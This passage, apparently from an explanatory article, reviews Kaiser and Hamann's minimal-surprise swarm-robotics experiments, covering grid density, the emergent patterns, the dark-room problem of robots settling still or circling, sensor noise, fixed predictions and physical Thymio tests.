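Only the predictions are scored, so evolution favours an action network only if it produces readings that its paired prediction network predicts well. Each run evolves 50 pairs of networks for 100 generations. The researchers test every pair ten times for 500 steps, starting the robots in random positions, and keep the worst of the ten scores.

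### Crowded, sparse and in between

The difficulty of prediction depends on how crowded the grid is. If 100 robots filled a 10 × 10 grid, none could move, and a network that always predicted "occupied" would be right every time. In a nearly empty grid, always predicting "empty" would be almost as accurate. The table compares the evolved swarms with a robot that makes the same guess for every cell while the other robots stand at random positions.

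| Grid | Cells occupied | Accuracy of one constant guess | Median accuracy of evolved swarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 × 15 | 44% | 56% | 71% |
| 20 × 20 | 25% | 75% | 80% |
| 29 × 29 | 12% | 88% | 93% |

The sparse swarm scores highest, mostly because the space around its robots is empty. The swarms beat a constant guess by the most on the 15 × 15 grid, where accuracy is lowest and the arrangement of neighbours matters most.

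Density also affects which patterns form. In *Engineered Self-Organization for Resilient Robot Self-Assembly with Minimal Surprise* (2019), Kaiser and Hamann report that on the 15 × 15 grid, 72% of 50 runs ended in some kind of cluster and 20% in lines. On the 20 × 20 grid, 42% ended with the robots scattered, 27% in pairs and 25% in lines. They avoided much higher or lower densities because a robot could then score well by turning on the spot and predicting that all or none of its neighbouring cells were occupied.

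### Standing still without a stop command

The researchers gave the grid robots no option to stop, to keep them from standing still, but after about 100 of the 500 steps almost all of them were staying in their cells. At the end of a typical run, no robots were moving on the 15 × 15 grid and 3% were moving on the 20 × 20 grid.

The robots stayed in place in two ways. Scattered robots turned constantly, which changes a robot's heading but not its position. Robots in clusters, lines and pairs drove into each other. In the clusters on the smaller grid, the robots chose to move forward in 91% of steps but advanced in less than 1%, because another robot occupied the cell ahead. Two robots face to face can block each other indefinitely, so each has a neighbour in front at every step. Rhinehart and colleagues had warned that surprise-minimizing robots might trap one another. In this case the trapping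 benefits both robots, because they share one score.

Kaiser and Hamann defend their approach against the dark-room problem by arguing that a swarm differs from a single agent in a static environment, because each robot is surrounded by others that can trigger more active behaviour. This is true in the early steps, while the robots are moving into place. But the disorder comes only from robots that run the same networks and are all rewarded for predictable sensor readings, so the swarm can end it by settling down. In an unstable environment such as Tetris, by contrast, new pieces keep falling however well the agent plays.

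Maintaining the quiet pattern can still take some skill. When the researchers removed 12 robots from a swarm that had formed lines, the share of robots standing in lines fell from 82% to 69%, then recovered to almost 80% after another 500 steps. When they moved 12 robots to random places instead, the share fell to 48% and recovered to 84%, averaged over 20 runs. The networks did not evolve further during these repairs, so the robots rebuilt the lines using the same rules that had formed them.

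Some of the variety in patterns may come more from the set-up than from evolution. Kaiser and Hamann generated 5,000 random pairs of networks, kept the pair that predicted best, and repeated this 50 times for each grid size. Evolved networks always predicted better, but on most grids their mix of patterns did not differ significantly from that of the random search. Lines, pairs and squares, which need exact positioning, appeared more often with evolution.

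### What the sensors cover

On the 20 × 20 grid, swarms behaved differently when their robots could sense different cells, even though the reward was the same. The figures come from 20 runs per design.

| Cells sensed | Lines | Pairs | Scattered | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 8 surrounding cells | 0% | 5% | 75% | 20% |
| 6 cells in front | 65% | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| 14 cells around the robot | 22.5% | 27.5% | 40% | 10% |

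Unreliable sensors reduced the variety. When each reading had a 15% chance of flipping, all 20 runs of the 14-cell design on this grid ended with scattered robots. A line falls apart if one false reading makes a robot turn, but a scattered robot loses little by turning. On the 15 × 15 grid, the same noise eliminated lines and favoured one large cluster. Noise that the robots could not control thus pushed the swarms towards arrangements that need less coordination.

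### Predictions fixed by the designer

Kaiser and Hamann steered the swarms by setting some of the predictions themselves, so that a robot could score well only by making those predictions come true. To encourage the robots to form lines, they fixed the predictions for the two cells in front of each robot and the two behind it at "occupied". In another version, they also fixed the predictions for the other ten cells at "empty". This left nothing for the prediction network to do, so they removed it.

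| Predictions | Runs ending in lines, 15 × 15 | Runs ending in lines, 20 × 20 |
|---|---|---|
| All free | 20% | 25% |
| Four fixed | 36% | 90% |
| All fourteen fixed | 100% | 100% |

The results can be explained by counting how many of its 14 predictions a robot can get right in each arrangement. When the predictions are free, a robot alone in an empty area can correctly predict that all 14 cells are empty. When four predictions are fixed as occupied, it can be right about at most ten cells, or 71%. A robot deep inside a line or a packed cluster can still be right about all 14, so some swarms still clustered with four predictions fixed, especially on the crowded grid. When all 14 are fixed, a robot inside a packed cluster is right about only four, and a line is the best remaining arrangement.

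The robots with fixed predictions implement Friston's reply to the dark-room objection. Their predictions act as prior preferences that experience cannot change, and they make being alone surprising. The example also supports the complaint about triviality, since the robots form lines because the researchers wrote lines into the predictions. Kaiser and Hamann describe the method as a special way of defining a task-specific fitness function. The robots in a finished line are as motionless as the scattered ones, so the designer only chose where they would come to rest.

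In *Self-Organized Construction by Minimal Surprise*, Kaiser and Hamann gave simulated robots the same choice between free and predefined predictions in a world with blocks to push. The project's website, *Minimize Surprise*, also lists collective perception among the tasks they have tried. *Evolving Collective Behaviors With Diverse But Predictable Sensor States* (2015) adds a reward for each sensory state a robot visits, on the grounds that a drive for accurate prediction needs to be paired with a drive for curiosity. This resembles adding a novelty bonus to SMiRL.

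### Real robots going in circles

Kaiser and Hamann used the Thymio II, a small two-wheeled robot, for physical tests. They first simulated ten of these robots in arenas of different sizes. The evolved networks reached a median prediction accuracy of at least 88%, against at most 58% for random ones, but the random networks behaved more diversely. The evolved swarms were less active than the random ones, and most stood still or turned on the spot. Many of the robots standing together had stopped because a safety rule halted them when they came close to one another.

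The researchers then scattered wooden cubes 2.5 cm wide over an arena of 2.2 by 2.9 metres and evolved the networks on four real robots there for about 65 minutes. A fifth robot, outside the arena, sent out each new pair of networks, and the four tested the pair for ten seconds and returned their scores. One of five runs failed because of connection errors. In the other four, the median accuracy of the best networks reached 91%. The robots drove in circles in three of these runs and backwards in one.

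Circling is an unusual kind of dark room because the robot keeps moving. It soon clears the cubes from its path, and after that the pressure sensor on its blade reads close to zero, the proximity sensors usually detect nothing, and the ground sensors keep detecting the same carpet. The reward depends only on sensor readings, so a robot whose sensors don't register its own movement gains nothing by stopping. There were only four usable runs, so the split between circling and reversing could easily have been different, but circling was also the most common result in the 20 simulated runs for each arena.

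In one simulated arena, a lamp hung above the centre, and a circling robot sensed the light brighten and dim. In most runs the light was too weak for this to matter. In a few, the prediction network learned to follow the oscillation, so the robot kept moving through a changing but predictable scene. A SMiRL density model would have penalized the changes.
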